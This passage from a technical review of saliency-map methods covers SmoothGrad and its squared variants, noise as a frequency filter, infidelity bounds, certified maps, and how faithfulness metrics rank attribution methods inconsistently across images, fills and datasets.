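The output follows a straight line with a small ripple that repeats every 0.126. The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.1, but the gradient swings between −4 and 6. Noise shrinks the ripple in the averaged function and leaves the line alone:

$$f_\sigma'(x) = 1 + 5\,e^{-1250\,\sigma^2} \cos(50x)$$

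With $\sigma = 0.01$ the map still varies by 4.4 on either side of 1. With $\sigma = 0.05$ it varies by only 0.22.

At $x = 0$, the gradient is 6 and SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.05$ gives 1.22. If $x$ rises by 0.001, the output rises by 0.0060, as the gradient predicts, while SmoothGrad predicts 0.0012. If $x$ rises by 1, the output rises by 0.97, while SmoothGrad predicts 1.22 and the gradient predicts 6.

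The next table gives the infidelity of both maps for Gaussian changes of different sizes, as a share of the blank map's score $D$. It uses raw scores because optimal scaling would give every nonzero map of a single pixel the same score.

| Standard deviation of the change in $x$ | Gradient (6) | SmoothGrad (1.22) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.003% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 720% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 2,450% | 7% |

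Smoothing ruins an almost perfect map when the changes are tiny, but it turns a map far worse than a blank one into a good one when they are large. In the middle row, the test noise equals the noise used to smooth the map, so SmoothGrad has the lowest possible infidelity. It still leaves more than half of $D$ unexplained, because no single slope describes changes comparable in size to the ripple well.

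Smoothing can also reverse the gradient's sign. At $x = 0.063$ the gradient is −4 and the smoothed value is 0.78. A small increase in the pixel's brightness lowers the output there, and a large increase raises it.

### Squared gradients and their variance

Two variants of SmoothGrad square the gradients. Squared SmoothGrad averages the squares, and VarGrad, from Adebayo and colleagues, takes the variance across the noisy copies. For each pixel,

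$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\partial_i f)^2\big]}_{\text{squared SmoothGrad}} = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\partial_i f]\big)^2}_{\text{SmoothGrad, squared}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\partial_i f)}_{\text{VarGrad}}$$

A pixel can therefore get a high value in squared SmoothGrad either because the output consistently depends on it or because its gradient fluctuates. These are the values at $x = 0$ with $\sigma = 0.05$:

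| Map | Line alone, $f(x) = x$ | Line with ripple |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 1.22 |
| Average absolute gradient | 1 | 3.3 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 1 | 13.9 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 12.5 |

The ripple hardly affects the output over long distances, but it accounts for about nine tenths of squared SmoothGrad. More noise doesn't remove it, because squared gradients can't cancel when averaged, and the average settles at 13.5. VarGrad leaves out the linear part completely. For the linear model $3x_1 + x_2$ it gives (0, 0), although the two pixels determine the whole output.

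Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, derived this property of VarGrad from a Taylor series. Their formula for VarGrad contains only derivatives of the gradient, never the gradient itself. To a first approximation, the value for pixel $i$ is

$$\sigma^2 \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\right)^2$$

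so VarGrad is mainly a map of curvature. It may still resemble a gradient map if a network's output is most curved where it is also steepest, but nothing in the method guarantees this.

For SmoothGrad, the series with one pixel is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f'(x + \varepsilon)\big] = f'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} f'''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8} f^{(5)}(x) + \dots$$

Seo and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad doesn't smooth the gradient, because the series contains the unchanged gradient plus higher derivatives and no separate smoothing term. This conclusion is mistaken, because the higher derivatives do the smoothing. In the example with $\sigma = 0.05$, the series multiplies the ripple's slope by

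$$1 - 3.13 + 4.88 - 5.09 + 3.97 - \dots = 0.044$$

which is exactly the reduction from 5 to 0.22. Stopping after the second term would instead enlarge the ripple's slope to more than twice its original size and reverse its sign, so a short series is useless at this noise scale.

The series also requires a smooth function. In a ReLU network, all higher derivatives are zero except at the kinks, so under the formula SmoothGrad would equal the gradient and VarGrad would be zero everywhere. In practice, the noisy copies of an image fall on both sides of the kinks, so SmoothGrad and VarGrad do change the map. Seo and colleagues assume a smooth function that approximates the network. They did not test the series numerically because computing it for an image is intractable.

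### Noise as a frequency filter

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, generalise the ripple to any function by writing it as a sum of waves. "Frequency" here means how fast the output oscillates as a pixel's value changes, which is separate from fine detail across the photograph. Taking the gradient of a wave $\sin(kx)$ multiplies its height by $k$, so fast waves dominate the raw map. Gaussian noise then shrinks the wave, and SmoothGrad multiplies its height by

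$$k\, e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$$

This factor is largest at $k = 1/\sigma$ and falls off on both sides, so each noise scale emphasises one band of frequencies. Two noise scales can therefore rank the same pixels differently. If we add a second pixel to the example, so that $f = x_1 + 0.1\sin(50x_1) + 2x_2$, the gradient at $x_1 = 0$ is (6, 2), while SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.05$ gives (1.22, 2).

Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer squared gradients, since signed values can cancel and change sign with the noise scale. They derive a similar filter for squared SmoothGrad, but the derivation wrongly treats a product of two functions as a convolution. The resulting formula depends only on the strength of each frequency, which is the same wherever one evaluates the function, so it would give every image the same map. It also implies that noise of 0.05 nearly eliminates the ripple's contribution, which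 actually stays at about 12.5. Their practical observation that squared maps vary with the noise scale still holds. In the two-pixel example, where $\cos(50x_1) = -0.2$, the squared gradient is (0, 4) and squared SmoothGrad is about (13.4, 4).

Two proposed methods avoid an arbitrary choice of $\sigma$. One selects the noise scale whose frequency band best matches the classifier. For Gaussian noise, this means summing the squared SmoothGrad map over all pixels, multiplying the total by $\sigma^{5/2}$, and choosing the $\sigma$ with the largest product.

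This rule depends on the faulty formula, and it yields no maximum for the ripple or even for a straight line, since the squared map levels off while $\sigma^{5/2}$ keeps growing. For a ResNet-50, it yields a maximum at $\sigma = 0.5$ in one of Mehrpanah and colleagues' examples. They blend the image with noise using weights that add up to 1, so the image at this maximum would be half noise. The maximum may arise simply because the photograph fades as the noise increases. They say that "optimal" refers to the amount of information extracted, whether or not a person would find it relevant.

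The other proposal, SpectralLens, averages the squared maps over many noise scales, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. We then don't have to choose a single $\sigma$, but we do have to choose how to weight the scales. If we averaged signed maps of the ripple this way, the result would be 1 ± 0.13, because nine tenths of the scales are above 0.1 and remove the ripple almost completely. A companion map, ArgLens, records the noise scale at which each pixel's value peaks, information that the average loses.

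In their insertion and deletion tests on ImageNet and Food101, squaring the gradients generally improved the scores. The comparison is hard to interpret because they ranked pixels by the negative of each signed map. They justify this by the minus sign in their frequency formula for the gradient, but the formula with that sign already equals the ordinary gradient and needs no correction. In a linear model with a black baseline, the reversed ranking starts with the pixels that count most against the class.

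### When smoothing provably lowers infidelity

Yeh and colleagues proved two theorems about smoothing. Let $\Phi_k$ be the average of a map $\Phi$ over nearby images $z$, with weights $k(x, z)$ that add up to 1. Theorem 4.1 states that

$$\mathrm{SENS}(\Phi_k, x) \leq \int \mathrm{SENS}(\Phi, z)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

where SENS is max-sensitivity. The smoothed map is at most as sensitive as the original map is on average in the neighbourhood. The reason is that an average of changes can't be longer than the average length of those changes, provided the weights move along with the image.

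The theorem doesn't guarantee that smoothing makes the map more stable at every image. If the original map is constant near $x$ but has a jump further away, smoothing spreads the jump and makes the map at $x$ more sensitive. The theorem also applies to raw maps, while the published scores use maps scaled to length 1. If the noisy gradients nearly cancel, the smoothed map is very short, and a tiny change can turn it in a very different direction.

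Theorem 4.2 concerns infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k, x) \leq \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, z)\, k(x, z)\, dz$$

Both constants compare average squared quantities. $C_1$ is large if the output's response to the perturbation varies between $x$ and its neighbours. $C_2$ is small if the neighbours' maps make errors in opposite directions, which cancel when averaged. If the fraction in front of the integral is below 1, the smoothed map is certain to be more faithful than the neighbours' maps are on average.

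The theorem as printed requires $C_1 \leq 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. This condition can't be right, because at $C_1 = 0.5$ the fraction is negative and infidelity would have to be below a negative number. The bound makes sense only for $C_1 < 1/4$. Applying the triangle inequality to Yeh and colleagues' definitions gives a better bound, with denominator $(1 - \sqrt{C_1})^2$, that works for every $C_1$ below 1.

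In the ripple example, the conditions hold when the perturbation lowers $x$ by 0.5 and we smooth the gradient at $x = 0$ with $\sigma = 0.05$. The true drop in the output is nearly the same at all neighbouring points, so $C_1$ is about 0.0001. The gradients' errors mostly cancel, so $C_2$ is about 0.005. Smoothing therefore reduces infidelity from a neighbourhood average of roughly 3.1 to 0.015, about half a per cent of that average.

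If the perturbation lowers $x$ by only 0.001, the gradient at each neighbour correctly predicts the drop there. Its error as a prediction for $x$ comes entirely from the difference between the neighbour and $x$, so $C_1$ is about 1 and neither version of the bound guarantees any benefit from smoothing. The same holds for gradient maps in general, because the gradient is already the best map for tiny changes.

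### The published scores

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing with 200 copies of each image, adding uniform noise of up to 0.2 to every pixel value, which gives a standard deviation of about 29 brightness levels. They used the same noise range for all datasets. They scored maps of rates using noisy baselines, and maps of contributions by removing squares. Each table cell gives the score before and after smoothing.

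| Dataset and map | Infidelity | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rates: gradient | 4.12 → 1.84 | 0.86 → 0.23 |
| MNIST, rates: Integrated Gradients | 2.75 → 1.52 | 0.77 → 0.22 |
| MNIST, rates: Guided Backpropagation | 4.13 → 1.84 | 0.85 → 0.23 |
| MNIST, contributions: gradient | 2.38 → 1.89 | 0.56 → 0.28 |
| MNIST, contributions: Integrated Gradients | 1.88 → 1.72 | 0.47 → 0.26 |
| MNIST, contributions: Guided Backpropagation | 2.38 → 1.88 | 0.58 → 0.29 |
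| CIFAR-10: gradient | 15.99 → 13.94 | 1.15 → 1.15 |
| CIFAR-10: Integrated Gradients | 16.03 → 15.90 | 1.08 → 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10: Guided Backpropagation | 15.99 → 13.93 | 1.18 → 1.15 |
| ImageNet: gradient | 0.25 → 0.24 | 1.16 → 0.59 |
| ImageNet: Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.93 → 0.48 |
| ImageNet: Guided Backpropagation | 0.15 → 0.15 | 1.09 → 0.41 |

They write that smoothing improved both scores for every map and dataset. To two decimals, however, smoothing did not change the infidelity of Guided Backpropagation on ImageNet or the max-sensitivity of the gradient on CIFAR-10.

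On MNIST, smoothing clearly improved both faithfulness and stability. On ImageNet, max-sensitivity fell by about half or more, but infidelity changed by at most 0.01, which is too little to establish a gain in faithfulness. On CIFAR-10, smoothing the gradient lowered infidelity but didn't improve stability. Since a scaled score can't exceed $D$, the average $D$ on CIFAR-10 must be at least 16.03, and the smoothed gradient explains at least 13% of that average.

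A small study with 16 people found little practical benefit from smoothing. Yeh and colleagues trained one classifier to use a picture of a bird or frog and another to use the caption beside it, then asked participants to infer from the map which of the two a classifier used. Smoothing lowered the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but participants' accuracy changed only from 47% to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Participants gave only 32 answers for each kind of map, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

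Yeh and colleagues recommend only modest smoothing. Averaging the gradient of their two-pixel staircase function over a very large neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5) at every point. This map correctly predicts that the function's output rises by 2 when the second pixel rises by 4, but it is wrong for small changes and is the same for every image. With such a large radius on a photograph, the noise would obscure the picture, and the map would contain little information about the individual image.

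### Distance from the raw gradient

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, reach the less favourable conclusion that smoothing increases stability but reduces fidelity. They define both terms differently from Yeh and colleagues. Stability means that the map hardly changes when one training example is replaced and the network is retrained, and fidelity means closeness to the unsmoothed map.

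Their upper limit for the instability of SmoothGrad falls with the noise scale in proportion to

$$\sigma^{-1/(1 + \beta c)}$$

where $c$ sets the size of the training steps and $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the training loss changes. If $\beta c = 1$, doubling $\sigma$ lowers the limit by 29%. The limit is below the one for the plain gradient only when $\sigma$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the network's weights.

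Part of this improvement may come from the scale of the maps. Ye and Farnia measure the distance between raw maps and rescale noisy images to bound their length, which also bounds the logits. If no logit exceeds $S$ in absolute value, the smoothed gradient has length at most about $0.8\,S/\sigma$. As the noise level $\sigma$ grows, all maps shrink towards zero, and so does the distance between them, even if they point in unrelated directions. Shrinking the maps doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio used by Woerl and colleagues, and in their experiments smoothing Integrated Gradients didn't raise that ratio.

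For fidelity, Ye and Farnia prove that the average distance between the smoothed and the raw gradient is at most

$$\Lambda\, \sigma \sqrt{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of pixel values and $\Lambda$ depends on the weights. This is an upper limit, so the actual distance needn't keep growing. In the ripple example it levels off at 5 or less. The limit also can't hold for a network with kinks, because right beside a kink even the faintest noise changes the gradient by half the size of the jump.

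Experiments on standard image datasets fit the general pattern. One compared networks trained on two separate parts of ImageNet. For the same test image, the networks' SmoothGrad maps were more alike than their raw gradients, but the maps looked quite different from those gradients. Adding more noise made the maps more like each other and less like the raw gradients.

These results are compatible with the lower infidelity that Yeh and colleagues measured. At $x = 0$ in the ripple example, smoothing moves the map from 6 to 1.22. This is a large loss of fidelity in Ye and Farnia's sense, but the smoothed map is far better at predicting the effect of large input changes. Distance from the raw gradient measures a loss of faithfulness only if the user cares about infinitesimal changes.

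*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the frequency analysis, also takes the raw gradient as its standard. It measures a map's unfaithfulness by the "explanation gap", the difference between the map's average spatial frequency and the raw gradient's. Grainy maps have a high average frequency. In units of $10^{-4}$, SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency from 0.263 to 0.247 for a ResNet-50, but only from 0.222 to 0.221 for a vision transformer.

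The gap is a weak test because very different maps can be equally grainy. Turning the gradient map upside down moves every value to the wrong pixel but leaves the gap at zero. This insensitivity to shifts and rotations is a serious defect in a test of faithfulness, though the follow-up presents it as an advantage. Judging by the numbers, smoothing does seem to remove little grain from the transformer's maps.

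### Choosing the noise for each image

If the right amount of smoothing differs between images, a method could set it from the network's response to noise. Murphy and Shrestha include such an option in Reveal-IG, a variant of Integrated Gradients whose path runs through noise distributions instead of single images. At the start, each pixel varies randomly around the dataset's average colour. The mean then moves towards the input image while the noise shrinks to a final scale $\sigma_{\text{final}}$.

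Let $G$ be the network's average output under the current distribution, $\mu_i$ the mean of pixel $i$, and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of its noise. The attribution adds the effects of both changes along the path:

$$A_i = \underbrace{\int \frac{\partial G}{\partial \mu_i}\, d\mu_i}_{\text{moving mean}} \;+\; \underbrace{\int \frac{\partial G}{\partial \sigma_i}\, d\sigma_i}_{\text{shrinking noise}}$$

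The attributions add up to the change in the noise-averaged output $G$ between the two ends, so the map is complete for $G$. Their total generally differs from the total for the clean photograph.

The standard version ends at $\sigma_{\text{final}} = 0.25$ in standardised pixels, or about 14 brightness levels. The adaptive version uses, for each image, the largest noise that keeps the average logit at or above 95% of its clean value. An image whose classification survives heavy noise therefore gets more smoothing than one whose classification depends on fragile detail.

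This rule limits how far the averaged output can fall below the original, but it doesn't ensure that their slopes are similar. In the ripple example at $x = 1$, the averaged output stays above 95% of the original at every noise scale, even though the gradient changes completely. The rule also depends on where the logits' zero lies, although shifting every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. With a clean logit of 20, the average may fall by 1. If we add 80 to every logit, it may fall by 5, so the rule allows more noise.

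Murphy and Shrestha also compare SmoothGrad with the plain gradient on a thousand ImageNet photographs, using two scores. The first is insertion minus deletion, with pixels ranked by absolute value, and the second is the average correlation from the Sensitivity-n test.

| Map | Insertion − deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion − deletion, ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity-n, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity-n, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
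| Gradient | 0.021 | 0.073 | −0.004 | −0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 | 0.326 | −0.001 | −0.006 |
| Reveal-IG, $\sigma_{\text{final}} = 0.25$ | 0.196 | 0.377 | 0.080 | 0.081 |

SmoothGrad is much better than the gradient at finding influential pixels, so it is more faithful by this test. But the sum of its signed values doesn't predict the effect of removing random sets of pixels at all. This second comparison is unfair to both gradient maps, because their values are rates of change, not contributions. Reveal-IG's correlation of 0.08 is the highest in the experiment, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Reveal-IG also takes 1.1 seconds per image, about seven times as long as Integrated Gradients.

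### Certified maps

Smoothing can also guarantee stability, with a method first used to certify a classifier's predictions. Suppose we compute the map for many noisy copies of an image and record how often each pixel is among the top 10%. If a pixel is in the top group for a share $p$ of all possible copies, with $p$ above one half, it keeps its majority for every change in the image shorter than

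$$R = \sigma\, z_p$$

where $z_p$ is the value below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. For $p = 0.9$ this is 1.28. No attack within that distance can vote the pixel out of the map, whatever the network's curvature.

The guaranteed distance is short for photographs. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.19, but changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 8 brightness levels, the limit in one of Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks, moves the image by 12.2. Larger noise extends the guarantee, but the votes then describe the network's behaviour on very noisy images. The certificate also does not measure faithfulness, since a map that highlights the centre of every photograph would receive every vote.

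### Changing the network instead

Smoothing the map leaves a mismatch between the averaged function that the map describes and the network that makes the predictions. Training a smoother network avoids this, because its raw gradient is already stable. Yeh and colleagues argue that adversarial training does so, based on an upper limit for the loss on images altered by at most $\varepsilon$. For two classes,

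$$\text{adversarial loss} \;\leq\; \text{ordinary loss} + \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla f\|\big] + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max \|H\|\big]$$

where $H$ is the Hessian and the maximum is over the allowed alterations. They conclude that lowering the adversarial loss also lowers the gradient and the curvature. The inequality doesn't prove this, because training reduces the left side, and a small left side is compatible with a large right side. A network can be highly curved in places where the curvature doesn't raise the loss.

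The paper's measurements are more convincing than its argument. When the network itself is smooth, there is little error left for smoothing the map to remove. On an ordinary MNIST network, smoothing lowered the infidelity of gradient times input from 2.42 to 1.88. On an adversarially trained network in the same experiment, infidelity was already 0.36, and smoothing lowered it only to 0.35. Smoothing still made that network's maps more stable, lowering max-sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.13.

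Smoother activation functions have a similar effect. In the follow-up to the frequency analysis, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained convolutional networks on Imagenette with either ReLU or softplus units, stopping at a fixed validation accuracy to keep the comparison fair. The average frequency of the gradient maps was 0.390 for ReLU and 0.202 for softplus. SmoothGrad lowered the ReLU average to 0.286 but the softplus average only to 0.196. The softplus network's plain gradient maps were therefore less grainy than the ReLU network's smoothed maps.

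The clean map of a retrained network is faithful to that network, but it isn't evidence about the original network. A hospital that already uses a ReLU classifier can't audit it by training a softplus version and examining the new maps. Retraining helps only if the new network is also used to make the predictions, and that network may be less accurate, as Bansal and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet was.

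Yeh and colleagues mention averaging the network's predictions over noisy copies of each image as an alternative that needs no retraining. If a developer deploys this averaged classifier and averages the same output that the map explains, SmoothGrad is the averaged classifier's ordinary gradient, apart from sampling error. Each prediction then takes one run of the network per noisy copy, and accuracy depends on how well the network classifies noisy images.

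## Do faithfulness metrics agree on which method is best?

In Murphy and Shrestha's comparison, SmoothGrad did far better than the plain gradient on insertion minus deletion, but the two did equally badly on the Sensitivity-n test. Such conflicts can arise in two ways. A metric may favour different methods on different images, so its result depends on which images are sampled. Or two metrics may each rank the methods consistently, but in different orders.

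### One metric across many images

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed their approach from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. An unreliable test can't be valid, although a reliable one may still measure the wrong thing. Checking whether a faithfulness metric is valid would require the true attribution map, which nobody has, so Tomsett and colleagues checked reliability.

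They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and scored maps for all 10,000 test images. The maps came from the absolute gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP (which averages DeepLIFT maps over several baselines to approximate Shapley values), deep Taylor decomposition (which gives only positive values) and, for comparison, an edge detector. One of their metrics, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), replaces up to $L = 100$ pixels in the order of the map and averages the drop in the class probability:

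$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big( p_c(x) - p_c(x^{(k)}) \big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements. A large value is good if the most relevant pixels are replaced first, and a small value is good if the least relevant are replaced first. Their other metric, which they call "faithfulness", changes 100 pixels one at a time and correlates the drops with the pixels' attributions.

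| Kind of reliability | Question | Statistic | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | Does a metric rank the methods in the same order on every image? | Krippendorff's α | 0.04 to 0.48 |
| Inter-method | Do the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image? | average rank correlation | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Internal consistency | Do two metrics agree on which images a method explains well? | rank correlation | −0.22 to 0.77 |

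The inter-rater statistic treats each image as a judge who ranks the methods. It compares the observed disagreement between images, $D_o$, with the disagreement that random rankings would produce, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An α of 1 means that the metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image, and 0 means that the order is random. With only two methods and many images, α is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of images on which the metric favours the first method. An α of 0.04 corresponds to a 60–40 split and 0.36 to an 80–20 split. Tomsett and colleagues cite 0.65 as a common minimum, which would require a split of about 90–10.

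Implementation details had a large effect. Without the edge detector, AOPC (most relevant pixels first) had an α of 0.37 when the dataset's mean colour replaced the pixels, but only 0.13 with random colours. Switching to random colours also changed the best method from gradient times input to DeepSHAP. Including the edge detector raised α for the mean-colour version from 0.37 to 0.48, because this metric ranked the edge detector low on most images. A metric can therefore appear more reliable just because the comparison includes a method that is easy to rank.

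Tomsett and colleagues conclude that dataset averages poorly predict which method will do best on a new image. The averages themselves can still be precise with enough images. If one method scores better than another on 60% of 10,000 images, the standard error of that share is half a percentage point, so the winner is clear. With 50 images, as in Yeh and colleagues' tables, the standard error is 7 points, and the winner could easily change with a different sample.

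A low α may mean that the metric is noisy, or that different methods work best on different images. Scoring the same map repeatedly would distinguish these explanations. Tomsett and colleagues didn't assess this kind of reliability because their methods and network are deterministic, but a metric that replaces pixels with random colours is not. Gevaert and colleagues computed Sensitivity-n 100 times on each of 256 images. On large photographs, the scores varied much less between repeats when the test removed random sets of image segments instead of pixels. A hundred random sets sample the combinations of a few segments better than those of 50,000 pixels.

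A correlation-based faithfulness score can be almost entirely sampling noise. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) applied faithfulness correlation, a metric similar to Sensitivity-n, to several convolutional networks and vision transformers. The average scores lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no difference between the methods (p = 0.57). The scores of single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. Chance alone would produce about the same spread, because the default protocol used only 20 random sets of pixels, and a correlation computed from 20 unrelated pairs has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23.

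### Two metrics on the same maps

Gevaert and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 attribution methods and eight datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, with 256 correctly classified images from each. Most pairs of metrics had low correlations. They think some metrics, including Infidelity, Sensitivity-n and IROF (deletion by whole image segments), don't necessarily measure the same thing as the others. Versions of one metric that differ only in how they fill in removed pixels agreed better. On ImageNet, their correlations were 0.75 to 0.87 for deletion (most relevant pixels first) and 0.54 to 0.89 for insertion. Gevaert and colleagues consider such versions largely redundant.

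This doesn't follow, because they computed each correlation across images for one method at a time and then averaged over methods. Suppose that two methods have these deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Fill | Method A, photo 1 | Method B, photo 1 | Method A, photo 2 | Method B, photo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Blur | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

For each method, photo 1 gets the lower score with both fills, so the correlation across images is perfect. But on both photographs, method A does better with the black fill and method B does better with blur. The correlation reflects only which photograph is easier to disrupt. Likewise, a low correlation across images doesn't show that two metrics would rank the methods differently.

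*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, by Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, compares how 14 metrics rank nine attribution methods and three control maps. Infidelity is not among the metrics. The study uses 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of methods that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. No two faithfulness metrics had a significant τ on every network and dataset. On ImageNet, the two that agreed most both correlate attributions with drops in probability. Their τ was 0.82 on a ResNet-50, which means they put 91% of the pairs in the same order, and 0.73 on a VGG-16.

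The largest of these benchmarks is LATEC, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024). It covers 17 methods and 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness (including infidelity), six stability and three how concise a map is. Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics within each group gave a method more similar ranks than chance would. On images, the metrics passed this test in most cases for KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines from the training data. They passed in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a variant of Grad-CAM). Random ranks would pass 10% of the time. The test is weak with at most 11 ranks per method, so a failure doesn't prove that the metrics rank at random.

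The metrics disagreed to a similar extent for all architectures and datasets, so Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting each method's average rank with its standard deviation. Expected Gradients ranked best overall. However, an average rank depends on the choice of metrics. At least six of LATEC's 11 faithfulness metrics remove or restore parts of the image in the order given by the attribution map, and only one is infidelity, so the average mostly reflects how well a method orders the pixels.

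Rankings can also change from one dataset to another. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with the much faster DeepLIFT. On ImageNet photographs, DeepSHAP was better on 60 to 80% of the images by most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST digits DeepLIFT was better on most images by almost every metric.

Architecture can also matter. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on a related metric for a ResNet and −0.093 for MaxViT-S, a network that combines convolutions with a transformer. The paper treats this reversal as a sign that the metric is unreliable. It could equally mean that Grad-CAM is less faithful on MaxViT-S, since Selvaraju and colleagues designed it for convolutional networks.

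### Values, order and the two ends of a map

Infidelity depends on a map's values and deletion only on their order, so the two metrics can rank maps differently even for a linear model. Suppose that removing the first pixel lowers the output by 4 and removing the second lowers it by 3. The map (3.4, 3.6) has nearly the right values in the wrong order, while (10, 1) has the right order but badly wrong proportions. When the test removes one pixel at a time, infidelity after optimal scaling is 0.36 for (3.4, 3.6) and 3.35 for (10, 1), so (3.4, 3.6) ranks higher. Deletion ranks (10, 1) higher because removing the first pixel first lowers the output faster. Magnitude Aligned Scoring is an attempt to combine information about values and order.

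Metrics based on order can also conflict with each other, depending on which pixels they remove first. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input and DeepSHAP did best. When they removed the least relevant first, the ranking reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input coming last.

They found two likely causes. First, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low values to large areas of uniform colour, and painting over these areas with the mean colour removes little information that the network uses. Second, painting over an edge leaves it visible with a different contrast, so deep Taylor decomposition did poorly when edges were painted over first.

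The other cause is negative attributions. When the test removes the least relevant pixels first, it starts with those that count most against the class. Removing them should raise the class probability, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the probability could barely rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 80%, gradient times input and DeepSHAP did better than a random order. A map that correctly identifies evidence against the class can fail this test when the probability is already near its limit. Measuring the log-odds instead of the probability would avoid this, as would starting with the pixels whose attributions are closest to zero.

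These tests can disagree even when their scores correlate positively, because a large drop is good in one removal order and bad in the other. For DeepSHAP, Tomsett and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between the AOPC scores for the two orders. So when DeepSHAP does well on an image by one test, it usually does badly by the other, probably because some images lose their class quickly whatever one removes. Gevaert and colleagues suggest measuring only one order to save computation, since the scores are strongly related, but doing so in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment would have hidden this disagreement.

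Gevaert and colleagues also found that, on most of the colour datasets, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which produce coarse maps, did well on some metrics, while DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients, which produce finer ones, did well on others. They suggest that the difference in resolution is responsible. This can't be the whole explanation, because in their detailed ImageNet comparison DeepSHAP strongly outperformed Grad-CAM on IROF, which removes whole segments and should suit a coarse map.

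### What replaces a removed pixel

Stassin and colleagues repeated each faithfulness metric with black, white and two kinds of random fill. For pixel flipping, another name for deletion, τ between two fills was sometimes below 0.2, meaning that only about 60% of the pairs of methods were in the same order under both. The choice of colour can change the ranking almost as much as the choice of metric. The exception was a version of deletion that removes 14 by 14 pixel patches, for which τ was always above 0.85. This is probably because a patch hides its contents whatever its colour, while scattered dots leave a photograph recognisable.

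Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, with 11 fills that included noise, single colours, local averages and changes to the image's frequencies. The deletion ranking again varied strongly with the fill. They showed that the ranking depends on the fill even in a linear model. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best possible order if zeros replace the pixels. They find that the gradient and SmoothGrad are best if the test adds uniform noise instead.

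The classifier $S(x) = x_1 + 10x_2$ at $(0.9, 0.05)$ shows why setting pixels to zero and adding noise can rank them differently. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the score by 0.9 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second. Adding noise between 0 and 1 raises it by 0.5 and 5 on average, in proportion to the weights alone. However, Picard and colleagues' result for noise has a sign problem. Noise that is never negative raises the score here, but a method does better on deletion when the score falls, so the best order would be the reverse of the gradient's. Their result holds if the test subtracts the noise or measures the size of the change.

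Insertion rankings varied much less with the fill, but Picard and colleagues don't regard this as a strength. Insertion starts with an image of only the fill, and they found that 80% of its score comes from images very unlike the training data. They suspect it rewards whichever map makes the image look normal again soonest. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, comes from the early steps, when the image is still close to the original.

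Recent papers deal with the problem by using several fills. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its metrics over black, mean-colour and blurred references, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) computes insertion minus deletion with two kinds of perturbation. Averaging makes a result less dependent on one arbitrary colour, but it can hide a conflict. In the earlier example with two photographs, the two methods get the same score when averaged over black and blur, although one is clearly better with black and the other with blur. Reporting the separate rankings as well is more informative, and is consistent with Sarpong and Commey's advice to report disagreements between metrics.

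### Images unlike the training data

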